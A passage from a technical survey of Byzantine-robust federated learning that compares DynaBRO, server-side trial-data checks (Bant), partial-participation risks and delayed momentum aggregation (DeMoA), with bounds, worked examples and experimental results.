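$$M\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\Big(\delta+\frac1n\Big)} + M^2\Big(\delta+\frac1n\Big)\frac{D}{T}.$$

The second term is harmless while $D$ is of order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to $D$. A run four times as long tolerates only twice as many such rounds, so the tolerable share falls as training gets longer. The result also requires all workers to draw on the same data.

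Dorfman and colleagues tested DynaBRO on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine and sending reversed gradients. They drew a new Byzantine set every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was steady throughout. Worker momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed even when the set changed only every 100 rounds, while $\beta = 0.9$ still did well when it changed every 20. This fits the length of history that momentum averages over, which is roughly 100 rounds for $\beta = 0.99$ and 10 for $\beta = 0.9$.

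In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, workers turned Byzantine at random, each for a fixed number of rounds. When about a tenth were Byzantine at any time, momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ did slightly better than DynaBRO given the same number of gradients. When a third or more were Byzantine, and attackers were sometimes in the majority, DynaBRO was clearly better. The experiments ran DynaBRO without its check on the two averages.

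### Checking gradients against the server's own data

A server can cope with a completely different Byzantine set in every round if it has some other source of information. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, give it a small trial dataset. The server takes a trial step with each worker's gradient and measures the change in the trial loss $\hat f$,

$$\hat f(x_t) - \hat f(x_t - \gamma g_i).$$

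It ignores gradients that raise the loss and gives the others more weight the more they lower it. The Byzantine workers may be a majority, as long as at least one worker is honest in each round. The lower bound does not apply because the server can compare the two worlds with its own data.

In the ten-worker example, suppose the trial data give exactly the true loss, $0.1x^2$, and the parameter is 5. A step with the attackers' value of $-1$ raises the loss, so the server immediately ignores both attackers, along with the three honest workers who sent negative numbers. If the weights depended on this round alone, the update would be about 2.8. This points the right way but is nearly three times as long as it should be, because the check gives more weight to honest workers whose noise happens to point downhill.

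Molodtsov and colleagues average each worker's weight over rounds so that an honest worker does not lose its influence because of one unlucky gradient. They acknowledge that this also lets attackers keep weight they gained earlier, so the server still drops any gradient that raises the trial loss in the current round, but it accepts a biased gradient that lowers the trial loss.

The remaining error in their theorem has one part that comes from differences between workers' data and another that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trial examples. The trial data must also resemble the workers' data, which is hard to ensure when the reason for using federated learning is that the server cannot have those data. A public or synthetic dataset may be close enough for some tasks.

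### When only some workers take part

When the workers are thousands of phones, the server usually samples only a few per round, so each worker's record is short and stale. If the server samples 1% of workers each round, a worker takes part about 30 times in 3,000 rounds, and an average of its last 25 gradients reaches back roughly 2,500 rounds. Different workers' averages also cover different rounds, which makes them harder to compare.

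Sampling can also give attackers a temporary majority. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, work out how often this happens. If the server samples $k$ of $n$ workers at random, the chance that exactly $b$ of them are Byzantine is

$$\frac{\binom{f}{b}\binom{n-f}{k-b}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 12 of 51 workers are attackers, a random sample of five has a Byzantine majority 7.8% of the time, so this will more likely than not happen within nine rounds. A sample of 15 has a Byzantine majority only 0.26% of the time, but over 3,000 rounds this is almost certain to happen at least once. A sample of 25 can never have one, because a majority would take 13 attackers. Krum also needs at least $2b+3$ vectors to withstand $b$ attackers, and a third of the samples of five contain too many attackers to meet that condition.

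Attackers who choose when to take part can make up more of a round than they would by chance. If all 12 attend every round and each honest worker attends a fifth of the time, attackers make up about 61% of a typical round. They can also save their attacks for rounds with few participants. Maric and Abbas suggest that the server wait until enough workers have reported, and that it cap the weight of workers who take part unusually often. A cap would also penalise honest workers with unusually good connections.

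*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that one round with a Byzantine majority can be enough to ruin a model. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) use a version of variance reduction in which the server clips the changes in gradient that workers send. This bounds the harm even if every sampled worker is Byzantine. The drawback is that workers must use large batches or occasionally compute gradients on all their data.

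### Delayed momentum aggregation

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) prevent the temporary majority altogether. The server stores the latest momentum from every worker and applies its robust rule to all $n$ vectors each round, including those of absent workers. Attackers therefore remain a minority of the vectors even when they are a majority of the sampled workers.

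In their method, DeMoA, each worker takes part with probability $p$. With $\alpha = 1-\beta$, and $r_{i,t}$ equal to 1 if worker $i$ takes part in round $t$ and 0 if not, its momentum is

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\alpha p)\,m_{i,t-1} + \alpha\, r_{i,t}\, g_{i,t}.$$

An absent worker's momentum fades slightly each round. At $\beta = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, the momentum averages over about 100 rounds but contains only about ten of the worker's gradients. It is therefore about as noisy as ordinary momentum at $\beta = 0.9$, but ten times as stale.

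Random attendance also makes honest vectors differ. If every gradient were the same vector, workers who had attended recently would still have longer momenta than the others. This part of the spread grows with the gradient, much like the data differences measured by $B^2$, and the two appear together in the theorem's condition,

$$\delta < \frac{1}{60c\,\big(B^2 + \alpha(1-p)\big)},$$

where $c$ is the constant in the aggregation rule's error bound. Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because it does not tighten without limit as $p$ approaches zero. But in their own example, with $c = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, it allows only one attacker in 600 workers at very low participation. Longer runs use a smaller $\alpha$, which relaxes the condition if $B = 0$. When it holds, the remaining error is of order $\delta\zeta^2$, as with full participation, and sampling fewer workers only makes training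 slower.

Otsuka and colleagues ran experiments in conditions well beyond those the theorem covers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and an average of 2.5 taking part per round, so about one round in 13 had a Byzantine majority. Methods that applied centred clipping only to the sampled workers collapsed in the first pass over the data, with or without momentum. On MNIST with half the workers taking part, where such a majority occurs about once in 2,200 rounds, they collapsed by the fourth pass. DeMoA kept training and reached the highest final accuracy in most settings, under five attacks that included *A Little Is Enough* and the mimic attack. A version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping adapted to momentum also avoided collapse in most cases but was less accurate.

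DeMoA did poorly with some other aggregation rules, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to low participation combined with more attackers than those rules can handle. The theorem covers attackers who know about the stored momentum, but the experiments include no attack designed to exploit it. Storage is also a limit, since with a million phones and a million four-byte parameters, the server would have to keep 4 terabytes of momentum, much of it from phones that may not take part again for a long time.
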